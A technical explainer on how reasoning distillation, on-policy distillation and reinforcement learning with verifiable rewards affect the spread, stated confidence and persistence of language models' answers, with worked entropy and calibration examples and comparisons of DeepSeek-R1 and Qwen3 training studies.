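# Does distilling chain-of-thought reasoning change how firmly a model holds its conclusions?

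## Background: how reasoning is trained into a model, and four meanings of holding a conclusion firmly

Reasoning distillation trains a language model to solve problems step by step. A stronger model, the teacher, writes out its working on a large set of problems, and a second model, the student, trains on that text until it writes similar working. The method is inexpensive and substantially raises scores in mathematics and programming. Its effect on how firmly the student holds a conclusion is harder to determine, partly because "firmly" can refer to several things: giving the same answer every time, claiming to be sure of it, or keeping it when a user objects. Training can increase one of these while reducing another, so this report defines them before presenting the evidence.

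### Output probabilities and reasoning traces

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, give the standard form. A token i with the score zᵢ has the probability

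p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the person running the model chooses. Near zero, the highest-scoring token wins every time; higher values give the others more of a chance. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. In many reasoning models a pair of tags marks where the trace starts and stops. Because each draw affects all the later ones, two runs on the same question can produce different traces, and these may end in different answers. The probability of a final answer a is therefore a sum over every trace r that the model might write:

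P(a | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(a | question, r)

These probabilities, taken over all possible answers, make up the answer distribution. Nobody can compute the sum directly because traces run to thousands of tokens, so researchers run the model many times and count how often it gives each answer. For multiple-choice questions, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a quicker method in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They cut the trace off at some point, appended a request for an answer, and read the probabilities of the option letters. This measures only the distribution given one particular trace so far. A model can put 99% on option B at the end of one trace and still end other traces on C.

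### Three ways to train reasoning

Reasoning training usually starts from a base model or an instruct model. A base model has learned to predict text from the web, books and code, and an instruct model is a base model that has also been trained as an assistant.

The simplest way to train reasoning into a model is supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces, which makes each successive token of the teacher's text more probable for the student. The traces record which token the teacher wrote at each position, but not how probable the alternatives were. The student is also trained only to continue the teacher's text, whereas in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that makes a wrong step in a maths solution, after which the teacher's original solution no longer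 shows how to continue.

On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on text it writes itself. The student produces a trace, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at every position in that trace, and training shrinks the gap between the two sets of probabilities, usually measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this full form, the student gets a correction at every token, covering the alternatives as well as the token it picked. Song and Zheng caution that even a capable teacher can mislead once the student's text has gone wrong. A variant, self-distillation, needs no stronger model because the teacher is a version of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as the worked solution.

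Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no teacher. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the others less. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled sixteen attempts per question. For a maths problem, each attempt scores 1 or 0, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen are right, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Apart from a reward for using the thinking tags, only correctness counts, so a correct answer gets the same reward however much the trace hedges.

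### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

The standard example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, by applying only RLVR to a base model of 671 billion parameters. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned on a few thousand readable traces, applied RLVR, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. Only the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps used reward models that stand in for human preferences.

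DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with no reinforcement learning afterward. One of these distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The same starting model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RLVR without distillation.

Some details of the training data are relevant to firmness. About 600,000 of the examples are reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1, after its first round of reinforcement learning and before any preference rewards. DeepSeek-AI kept only traces with correct answers, so a trace that ended in "I can't settle this" would have been filtered out. The data consist almost entirely of single exchanges, with an average of 1.0 or 1.1 rounds per conversation in every category, and DeepSeek-AI warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. The distilled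 models were trained on the same data, which contain hundreds of thousands of answers but hardly any replies to a user who disputes one. If a distilled model behaves oddly when a user pushes back, that gap in the data could explain it, independently of any effect of imitating traces.

### Which Qwen3 models are distilled

Alibaba trained most sizes of its Qwen3 family (2025) by distillation, so it is a mistake to use those sizes as a comparison group of "real" reasoning models, though they often serve as one. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the distilled models are the 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B (B stands for billions of parameters; A3B means that about three billion are active for any one token). They first learned from text that larger models had written, then went through on-policy distillation with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. *Does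 self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) draws the same line between distilled and non-distilled sizes.

Only the two teachers went through all four stages of training, and the first stage still involved imitation. The team fine-tuned each model on filtered traces from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, but deliberately kept this stage short. The second stage was RLVR on 3,995 problems. In the third, the team fine-tuned each model to work both with and without a reasoning trace. The fourth was general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including matching human preferences. Qwen3-32B is therefore a fair but imperfect stand-in for a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B is a distilled model, so comparing it with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B means comparing two kinds of distillation.

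| Model | Starting model | Reasoning training | Reinforcement learning of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B | Fine-tuning on R1 data | None |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B | Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | Fine-tuning on R1 data | None |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning on R1 data | None |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on R1 data | None after distillation |
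| Qwen3-0.6B to 14B, and 30B-A3B | Qwen3 base models | Fine-tuning on teacher text, then on-policy distillation | None described |
| Qwen3-32B and 235B-A22B | Qwen3 base models | Short fine-tuning on QwQ-32B traces, then RLVR | Yes, including preference rewards |

### Four things that firmness can mean

One meaning is concentration: how much of the answer distribution sits on a single answer. The usual measure of its opposite, dispersion, is entropy,

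H = −Σₐ P(a) log₂ P(a)

which comes out in bits. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer, and with four options it reaches its maximum, 2 bits, when each comes up a quarter of the time. Entropy takes no account of which answer is right.

Papers on this subject often report a "confidence" that measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are when it predicts a single token. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. The score rises with concentration because a more probable top token leaves less probability for the others, and their low probabilities raise the average. With k = 2, an even split scores 0.69 and a 98/2 split scores 1.97. The score is computed from the model's internal probabilities, not from anything the model states.

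Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either as a percentage or in words such as "probably". It is generated text like any other, and nothing forces it to agree with the answer distribution. Researchers check it, and token-level scores too, for calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Three measures are common:

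- Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Zero is perfect.
- The Brier score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate them at all, and anything lower means that wrong answers tend to carry more confidence than right ones.

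Calibration error and AUROC can disagree. A model that states 60% confidence on every question and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

Persistence is the extent to which a model keeps its answer after pushback, a user message that challenges the answer. The flip rate is the share of answers that the model changes after pushback. This rate means little unless it is split by whether the first answer was correct, because it otherwise counts dropping a wrong answer the same as dropping a right one.

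Responsiveness to evidence is how much the model's answer changes when the user's message contains something relevant to the question, such as an overlooked condition or a counterexample. Persistence is only desirable alongside responsiveness, because a model that never changes its answer has a flip rate of zero but cannot be corrected. The theory of rational updating addresses how much a reasoner should change its answer in response to a given piece of evidence.

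### One question asked a hundred times

Take a question with four options and ask a model 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation. It answers B 70 times, C 20 times, and A and D 5 times each. The entropy is

H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 2 × (0.05 × 4.322) ≈ 1.26 bits

out of a possible 2. The model leans clearly towards B but is some way from settled.

Now suppose that it adds "I am 95% sure" to every answer. If B is correct, the model is right 70% of the time and overstates its accuracy by 25 points. Its Brier score is 0.27, and it could have had 0.21 by saying 70%. If C is correct, the overstatement is 75 points and the Brier score 0.72. The entropy is 1.26 bits either way. The AUROC is 0.5 either way too, because a figure that never varies cannot rank anything. (Calibration studies pool many questions, but the arithmetic is the same on one.)

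Next, a user replies to each of the 100 answers with "I don't think that's right", giving no reason, and the model changes 40 of them. This 40% flip rate can't be worked out from the other two measures. Another model with the same 70/20/5/5 split and the same 95% stated confidence might change none of its answers, or all of them. A reader would therefore judge this model firm from its stated confidence alone but pliable from its flip rate alone.

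The answer distribution does provide a useful baseline, however. Two independent draws from it differ with probability 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.465, so a model that ignored the objection and sampled a new answer would flip 46 or 47 times in 100. This model flips less often than that, so its 40% flip rate is not evidence of caving in. If it had answered B 99 times out of 100, redrawing would account for only about 2 flips in 100, and a 40% flip rate would suggest that the user's message was the cause.

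Measuring responsiveness requires one more run, in which the user points out a condition in the question that rules out B. If the model abandons B nearly every time, it is reacting to the content of the message. If it abandons B at the same rate as when the user merely complained, the sound argument had no additional effect.

### Why blaming distillation takes a matched comparison

Showing that distillation makes a model scatter its answers more requires a matched comparison between models that share a starting model and differ only in the training under study. Li and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of maths problems, one by fine-tuning on a teacher's correct traces, one by on-policy distillation and one by RLVR, and kept the original as a reference. Differences between the versions are therefore very unlikely to come from anything except the training.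 The team acknowledges that the study covers only one starting model and only mathematics, and that it measures confidence from token probabilities alone.

The Qwen Team also ran a matched experiment, using an 8B model already fine-tuned on teacher text. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4%, in about a tenth of the computing time. But because both methods started from a distilled model, the experiment has no undistilled model for comparison, and the team measured problem-solving rather than how firmly the models held their conclusions.

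Most comparisons are less tightly controlled. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three instruct models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and a Llama 8B), two reasoning models (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) and three models distilled from R1 (Qwen-7B, Qwen-32B and Llama-8B). The distilled models changed their initial answers while reasoning far more often than the others. This finding is solid for those models, but distillation may not be the cause, because the models also differ in several other ways.

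The most obvious difference is the starting model. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not. A gap between them on commonsense questions could therefore have existed before any training on R1 traces. The 32B pair allows a cleaner comparison because both models were trained from Qwen2.5-32B.

Even there, the instruct model went through preference training on human feedback, while the distilled model, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out, did not. This confound is especially awkward for research on pushback, because preference training shapes how a model responds to users. A high or low flip rate in a distilled model may reflect the lack of preference training as much as the distillation.

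Both reasoning models in that study have 32 billion parameters, while two of the three distilled models have 7 or 8 billion, so a difference between the group averages partly reflects model size. The study also compares the 32B models alone, which removes this problem but not the others.

Prompt format is easier to overlook. To turn off reasoning in a Qwen3 model, the software places an empty pair of thinking tags before the answer, and the model has learned to reply directly after them. The model keeps its underlying ability to reason. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) uses base models as students because, it argues, when a student with its thinking switched off improves during distillation, it is hard to tell whether it learned from the teacher or returned to its old reasoning habit. Sampling settings often change along with the format. The Qwen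 Team ran its models at temperature 0.6 with thinking on and 0.7 with thinking off, where it also discarded more of the unlikely tokens and penalised repetition. Any of these settings can alter the entropy of the answers with no change in the model.

A completely undistilled control may no longer exist. DeepSeek-AI found that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the Qwen Team deliberately added text from its own earlier maths and coding models to Qwen3's pretraining data. Because of this problem, DeepSeek-AI repeated its reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, the month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. In practice, "undistilled" means that nobody deliberately fine-tuned the model on another model's traces.

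## How each kind of training changes the spread of answers

A matched comparison can show that training changed a model's answer distribution. The training objective, the quantity that the optimiser raises or lowers, suggests what change to expect. Imitation, on-policy distillation and RLVR have different objectives, which in theory shift the distribution in different directions. This is hard to check experimentally because most experiments measure the spread of the model's next tokens, and readers then take the results to describe the spread of its final answers.

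### Token entropy and answer entropy

Token-level entropy applies the entropy formula to the next-token probabilities at each position in a trace and averages the results. It costs almost nothing to record during training, so most papers report it. Answer entropy measures dispersion over final answers, and estimating it takes many complete runs per question. Since the final answer is part of the text, an exact identity connects the two:

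H(whole text) = H(answer) + H(text | answer)

The last term covers all the variation among texts that end in the same answer, such as differences in method or wording. The entropy of the whole text is roughly the average token entropy times the number of tokens. A trace of 2,000 tokens at an average of 0.3 bits therefore has about 600 bits of entropy, while a question with four options allows at most 2 bits of answer entropy. At least 598 of the 600 bits come from variation in how the model reaches its answer and words its reasoning. Training could therefore halve the token entropy and leave the answers as scattered as before, or make the model give the same answer every time with little change in token entropy.

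### Imitating a teacher's traces

Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens in the teacher's text, where p is the probability that the student gives each token. If the teacher's distribution at some position is q, the expected loss there is

−Σ q(i) log p(i) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training cannot alter H(q), which depends only on the teacher. It can only shrink the divergence, which reaches zero when p equals q. Given enough capacity and data, the student ends up with the teacher's own distribution. If the teacher ends 70% of its traces in B and 30% in C, so does the student, and imitation has neither sharpened nor scattered anything.

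Filtering the traces changes the spread of answers the student learns from. Suppose the teacher answers B 70% of the time and C 30%, and the developer keeps only correct traces, as DeepSeek did for R1's distilled models. If B is correct, all the remaining traces end in B. The same happens with C if C is correct, even though the teacher reached it only 30% of the time. Questions that the teacher never solves drop out. The student never sees the teacher give different answers to the same question, even if the teacher often did. The filter doesn't change the proportions among the correct traces, so it preserves the variety of correct methods.

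Real students can't copy a teacher perfectly. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved what follows for models with the usual softmax output. Once training has converged,

average H(student) = average H(teacher) + average KL(teacher‖student)

so the student's token entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the amount by which it fails to match it. Take a teacher that always answers B on one type of question and C on another, and a student that cannot tell the types apart. If the types are equally common, cross-entropy is lowest when the student answers 50/50 on both, which gives it one bit of entropy where the teacher has none. The split is also accurate for that student, since either answer would be right half the time. Extra spread after imitation can thus be honest uncertainty: the student has weaker grounds than its teacher, and its probabilities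 show it.

Zucchet and Linderman checked the result on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. Each model's entropy closely matched its training loss on the data it had last trained on, as the theory requires. Fine-tuning still lowered entropy everywhere, because the fine-tuning data had low entropy. The increase is relative to the teacher, or to the data that stand in for one, so a student's entropy can end up higher than its teacher's but well below where it started.

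### On-policy distillation and the reverse divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a different value if the two distributions trade places. Imitation minimises KL(q‖p), the forward divergence. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i))

The forward divergence is large when the student rarely writes something the teacher often writes, and the reverse divergence is large when the student writes something the teacher rarely does. A mode is a peak in the distribution, and *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) gives the standard names, mode-covering for the forward divergence and mode-seeking for the reverse.

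A small example shows how much the results of each kind of training can differ. Suppose the teacher answers B with 60% probability, C with 38%, and A and D with 1% each, and the student can produce only two distributions, one concentrated on B and one spread evenly over all four answers.

| Student's distribution | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| B 97%, the others 1% each | 1.09 | 0.43 |
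| 25% each | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The even student has the lower forward divergence, and the concentrated student has the lower reverse divergence. With the reverse divergence, C drops from 38% in the teacher to 1% in the student. This happens only because the student can't match the teacher. If it could, both divergences would be zero at the same point, and Zucchet and Linderman show that near that point they produce the same training steps.

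On-policy distillation differs from imitation in that it uses the student's own text and usually the reverse divergence. Zucchet and Linderman tested the effects of these two differences separately by training Qwen3-0.6B-Base on maths problems with all four combinations of text source and divergence, using three larger Qwen3 models as teachers. The forward divergence raised the student's entropy and the reverse lowered it, with every teacher and either source of text. Using the student's own text raised entropy slightly, by a third to a half as much as the choice of divergence changed it. Each curve comes from a single run, but the direction never varied. On-policy distillation's reputation for narrowing the spread of a model's answers therefore seems to come from the divergence that developers usually pair with it.

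*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) measures the effect. In the teacher, 18.5% of tokens had an entropy of at least 1.0, compared with 6.8% in a student trained with the reverse divergence. Some of the lost high-entropy tokens may have been places where the teacher could have gone on to a different answer, and others may have been choices between "so" and "therefore", but the count doesn't separate the two.

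Of the methods considered here, self-distillation is the most direct route to unjustified certainty. The teacher has the worked solution in its prompt, which narrows its next-token probabilities, and the student learns to match them without seeing the solution. Because the teacher is a version of the student, any narrowing also passes into the next teacher. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct this way on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Token entropy collapsed with the reverse divergence, and also when the teacher was always the latest copy of the student. Using a teacher that changed slowly prevented the collapse, as did blending the forward and reverse divergences.

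### RLVR on the questions it trains on

RLVR has no teacher distribution to copy. In the version with a penalty for leaving the starting model π₀, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to the probability of each answer a, with a multiplier λ to keep the total at 1:

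r(a) − β [log(π(a) / π₀(a)) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Every answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 60% and earns a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn 0. With β = 0.5, the factor is e² ≈ 7.39. The right answer's weight becomes 0.6 × 7.39 ≈ 4.43, against 0.4 for the wrong answers, so its probability rises to about 92%. With β = 0.25, the factor is e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and the probability rises to about 99%.

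Under the formula, ideal training multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor, so if the starting model used algebra twice as often as geometry in its correct solutions, the trained model would too. A right answer that starts at 1% rises to 7% with β = 0.5 and to 36% with β = 0.25. Zhou (2026) concludes in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that because the exact optimum never makes a right answer rarer, when RLVR does make one rarer, the cause must lie in how real training departs from that optimum.

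One departure is that many developers drop the penalty. A model that spreads its probability over ten correct solutions then gets the same reward as one that always writes the same solution, so the objective does not favour variety, while the sampling process favours uniformity. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a correct trace that is already likely turns up more often among the attempts, so training reinforces it more often and makes it more likely still.

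### How sharpening reaches questions where the favoured answer is wrong

The formula treats each question separately, but a model answers all questions with the same parameters. On many training questions, the model's most likely answer is correct, so any change that raises the probability of its most likely answer earns more reward there. On questions that are never checked, the same change also strengthens whichever answer was already most likely.

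Suppose the habit generalises perfectly, as if training raised every answer's probability to a fixed power and rescaled. Taking a 60% answer to 92% requires a power of about 5.9. On a question where a wrong answer has 70% and the right one 30%, the same power reduces the right answer to about 0.7%. In 16 tries, the starting model would almost certainly find the right answer at least once, while the sharpened model would have about a one in ten chance of doing so. Real training is surely less uniform than this, but the example shows how a model can become firmer on both questions while improving on only one.

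Even on questions in the training set, a model can lose a rare right answer. Zhou considers questions that the model answers correctly with a small but nonzero probability w. A group of eight attempts contains no right answer with probability (1 − w)⁸, which is 92% when w is 1% and 66% when w is 5%. In such a group every score equals the mean, so every attempt gets a weight of zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Meanwhile, updates from easier questions keep changing the shared parameters in ways that narrow the spread of answers, and the rare right answer can disappear before training ever reinforces it.

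Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the group-based algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, and with a modified version. When the starting model had failed all eight attempts at a question, the modified version replaced the reward with a pull back towards the starting distribution. Over three training runs, the modified version did better than GRPO both on single attempts and with hundreds of attempts. In a study of 3,000 questions, GRPO's losses occurred on the questions where the theory predicts them. The theory deliberately simplifies by assuming that each question has one correct and one incorrect family of traces, and Zhou does not claim that GRPO has to behave this way.

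### Entropy collapse

During RLVR, token-level entropy tends to fall quickly and stay low, which researchers call entropy collapse. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and saw entropy fall from about 0.25 to almost zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps (*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*).

The best-known account comes from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They found the pattern in every run that did not actively protect entropy, and fitted a simple law to accuracy R and entropy H:

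R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. On this law a model buys accuracy with entropy, and when H reaches zero accuracy stops at b − a. In runs on eleven open models without a penalty, Cui and colleagues saw entropy fall by 73% in the first twelfth of training, by which point the models had made 76% of their eventual gains.

They trace the fall to a covariance. For a small update at one position in the text, in the simplest version of the algorithm,

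change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), π(a) × A(a))

where η is the step size, π(a) is the probability of token a, and A(a) is its advantage, meaning how much better than average the attempts containing it did. The covariance is positive when likely tokens also tend to be the good ones, and entropy then falls. Suppose that a model chooses between two tokens with 80% and 20%, which is 0.72 bits. If the likelier token leads to more correct answers and training raises its score by 0.5, the split becomes 87/13 and entropy drops to 0.56 bits. If the rarer token is the better one and gets the same boost, the split becomes 71/29 and entropy rises to 0.87. Cui and colleagues found the covariance positive through most of training, as one would expect of a model whose first inclination is usually sound.

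*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to wrong attempts, where the effects on entropy reverse. Penalising a likely token spreads probability over other tokens, while penalising a rare one concentrates it. Entropy collapsed rapidly when training used only correct attempts and stayed high when it used only wrong ones.

Hao and colleagues also dispute how well the covariance predicts changes in entropy. Token by token, they found a rank correlation of 0.04 to 0.08 between the covariance estimate and the real change, against 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, seem to contradict them, since in their runs the covariance gave the right direction for 42 of 44 changes between saved versions of a model. The two tests probably measure different things. Hao and colleagues predicted entropy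 from the rewards, whereas Yu and colleagues appear to have used the changes in token scores that training had produced. The change in entropy follows almost arithmetically from those score changes, so the second test confirms how a distribution sharpens locally but doesn't establish that the rewards were responsible.

Some of the collapse in entropy, possibly a good part of it, comes from a default training setting. GRPO and similar algorithms cap how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, usually at 20% up or down. A token at 1% can then reach only 1.2%, while a token at 80% can reach 96%. The upper cap therefore holds back rare good tokens that would have raised entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper cap raises entropy and removing the lower one reduces it. In *Flexible Entropy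 Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied both caps during training and could raise or lower entropy as they chose.

### One try against many

Pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in k tries, says more about final answers than token entropy does. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

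and the benchmark score is the average over questions. Take one question that a model gets right 50% of the time and another that it gets right 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 27.5% and its pass@64 about 98%. If training moves the first question to 95% and the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 47.5% and pass@64 falls to 50%. A rise at k = 1 together with a fall at large k therefore means that right answers have become near-certain on some questions and have nearly disappeared on others.

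Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that pattern across several model families, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but their starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32B starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In a controlled run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. The number of questions with near 100% accuracy and the number with zero accuracy both increased.

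Luck does not explain the crossover on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, although a model can hit the right number by chance in hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues read the traces behind the rarest successes and found at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 questions that the starting model had solved, and for 23 of the 25 that the trained model had solved.

They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the starting model's. Pass@k improved a little but stayed below the starting model's, so matching the token entropy did not recover all the correct answers lost in RLVR. In another test, they added a small penalty (β = 0.001) for moving away from the starting model, and pass@128 was much lower than without it. This is puzzling if the penalty is supposed to be a safeguard, although the formula above predicts almost no restraint at such a small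 β.

Work from 2026 mostly reproduces the crossover. In *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, trained three models on GSM8K with GRPO, and in 15 of 18 comparisons the result was worse than the starting model at both 16 and 32 tries. They also trained the models with evolution strategies, a method that makes randomly altered copies of a model, scores each copy with the same checker, and moves the parameters towards the copies that did well. With a matched amount of computing, this raised average scores at 1, 16 and 32 tries. A checker's reward, then, does not have to narrow a model, and much of the narrowing must come from how GRPO turns rewards into updates. (GRPO did gain more at a single try, so part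 of the contrast may reflect how hard each method pushed.)

Researchers disagree about what the fall in pass@k at large k means. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR only makes a model better at finding solutions that its starting model could already produce. Chen, Zheng and colleagues object that standard training would lower pass@256 even if the model were learning new things. If a model solves a question once in eight tries, its estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. Further training on that question can't meaningfully raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model's answers. In their experiment, increasing training from 5 passes over the data to 20 raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on questions with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the starting model's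 on difficult benchmarks.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a similar result for a trillion-parameter model, with pass@1024 rising early in training and then levelling off while pass@1 kept rising. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RLVR can take a model beyond what it could do at the start if the order of the questions suits what the model can nearly do. The evidence now favours the moderate view that RLVR can add solutions, especially early in training, while long standard runs make answers more reliable but less varied.

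Distillation gives a different curve. Yue and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with an RLVR-trained version of that model. The distilled model scored clearly higher than the starting model at every k, which they attributed to new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher. Both trained models began from the same starting model, so this is close to a matched comparison, but their training data differed and the comparison includes only one distilled model.

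Pass@k scores can't show whether distillation makes answers more varied, because they depend only on the probability of the right answer. A model that always gives the same right answer scores perfectly at every k. The scores also don't reflect how the wrong answers are distributed. On a question with zero accuracy, a model may give one wrong answer 256 times or 256 different wrong answers. Both score zero, though they are opposite cases for judging how firmly the model holds its conclusions.

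### Which entropy did training remove?

In November 2026, Yu and colleagues argued that total entropy is the wrong quantity to watch, because it cannot distinguish a model that has stopped making errors from one that has lost valid alternatives. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h(p) the entropy of succeeding or failing. Then, exactly,

H(text) = h(p) + p × H(text | success) + (1 − p) × H(text | failure)

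They split the success term further, into variation between solution strategies and variation in how the model writes up a single strategy. A drop in the total can come from any of these parts. If failures become rarer, the model has learned something. If the write-ups become more uniform, little of value is lost. The drop is harmful when the model loses distinct, valid strategies.

Splitting token entropy by outcome in a similar way makes the logged average even harder to interpret. Failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models that Yu and colleagues examined. The direction was the same on questions with enough attempts of both kinds, and the confidence interval excluded equality for 10 of the 12 models. A model's average token entropy will therefore fall if training only turns failures into successes, even if its successful traces stay just as varied.

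The team trained Qwen2.5-3B and 7B with six variants of RLVR on the same 8,000 problems. Two of the variants, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, are Cui and colleagues' remedies for entropy collapse, and both act on the few tokens with the highest covariance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines Clip-Cov as cancelling the updates for a small share of those tokens, and KL-Cov as penalising changes from their earlier probabilities. Cui and colleagues had reported that both beat plain GRPO, which looks like good evidence for preserving entropy. Their summary for users of the verl training library, *Recipe* (2025), gives a 32B model's average over seven benchmarks as 45.8 with GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. KL-Cov at times kept more than ten times as much entropy as the baseline.

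Yu and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. The table gives percentages, and "strategies retained" is the effective number of distinct valid strategies relative to the starting model's.

| Model and training | Mean accuracy | Pass@64 | Strategies retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, starting model | 23.05 | 92.8 | 100 |
| 3B, GRPO | 24.43 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
| 3B, Clip-Cov | 27.75 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
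| 3B, KL-Cov | 23.35 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| 3B, GTPO | 24.03 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| 7B, starting model | 19.53 | 94.8 | 100 |
| 7B, GRPO | 31.69 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| 7B, Clip-Cov | 28.56 | none reported | 93.5 |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 35.72 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| 7B, GTPO | 31.37 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

At 3B, Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest entropy and the best mean accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and barely improved on the starting model. At 7B, KL-Cov performed best. The 7B Clip-Cov run failed between steps 3,600 and 4,000, when its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% as the model began to write until it hit the length limit without giving an answer. The table shows the last version before this failure.

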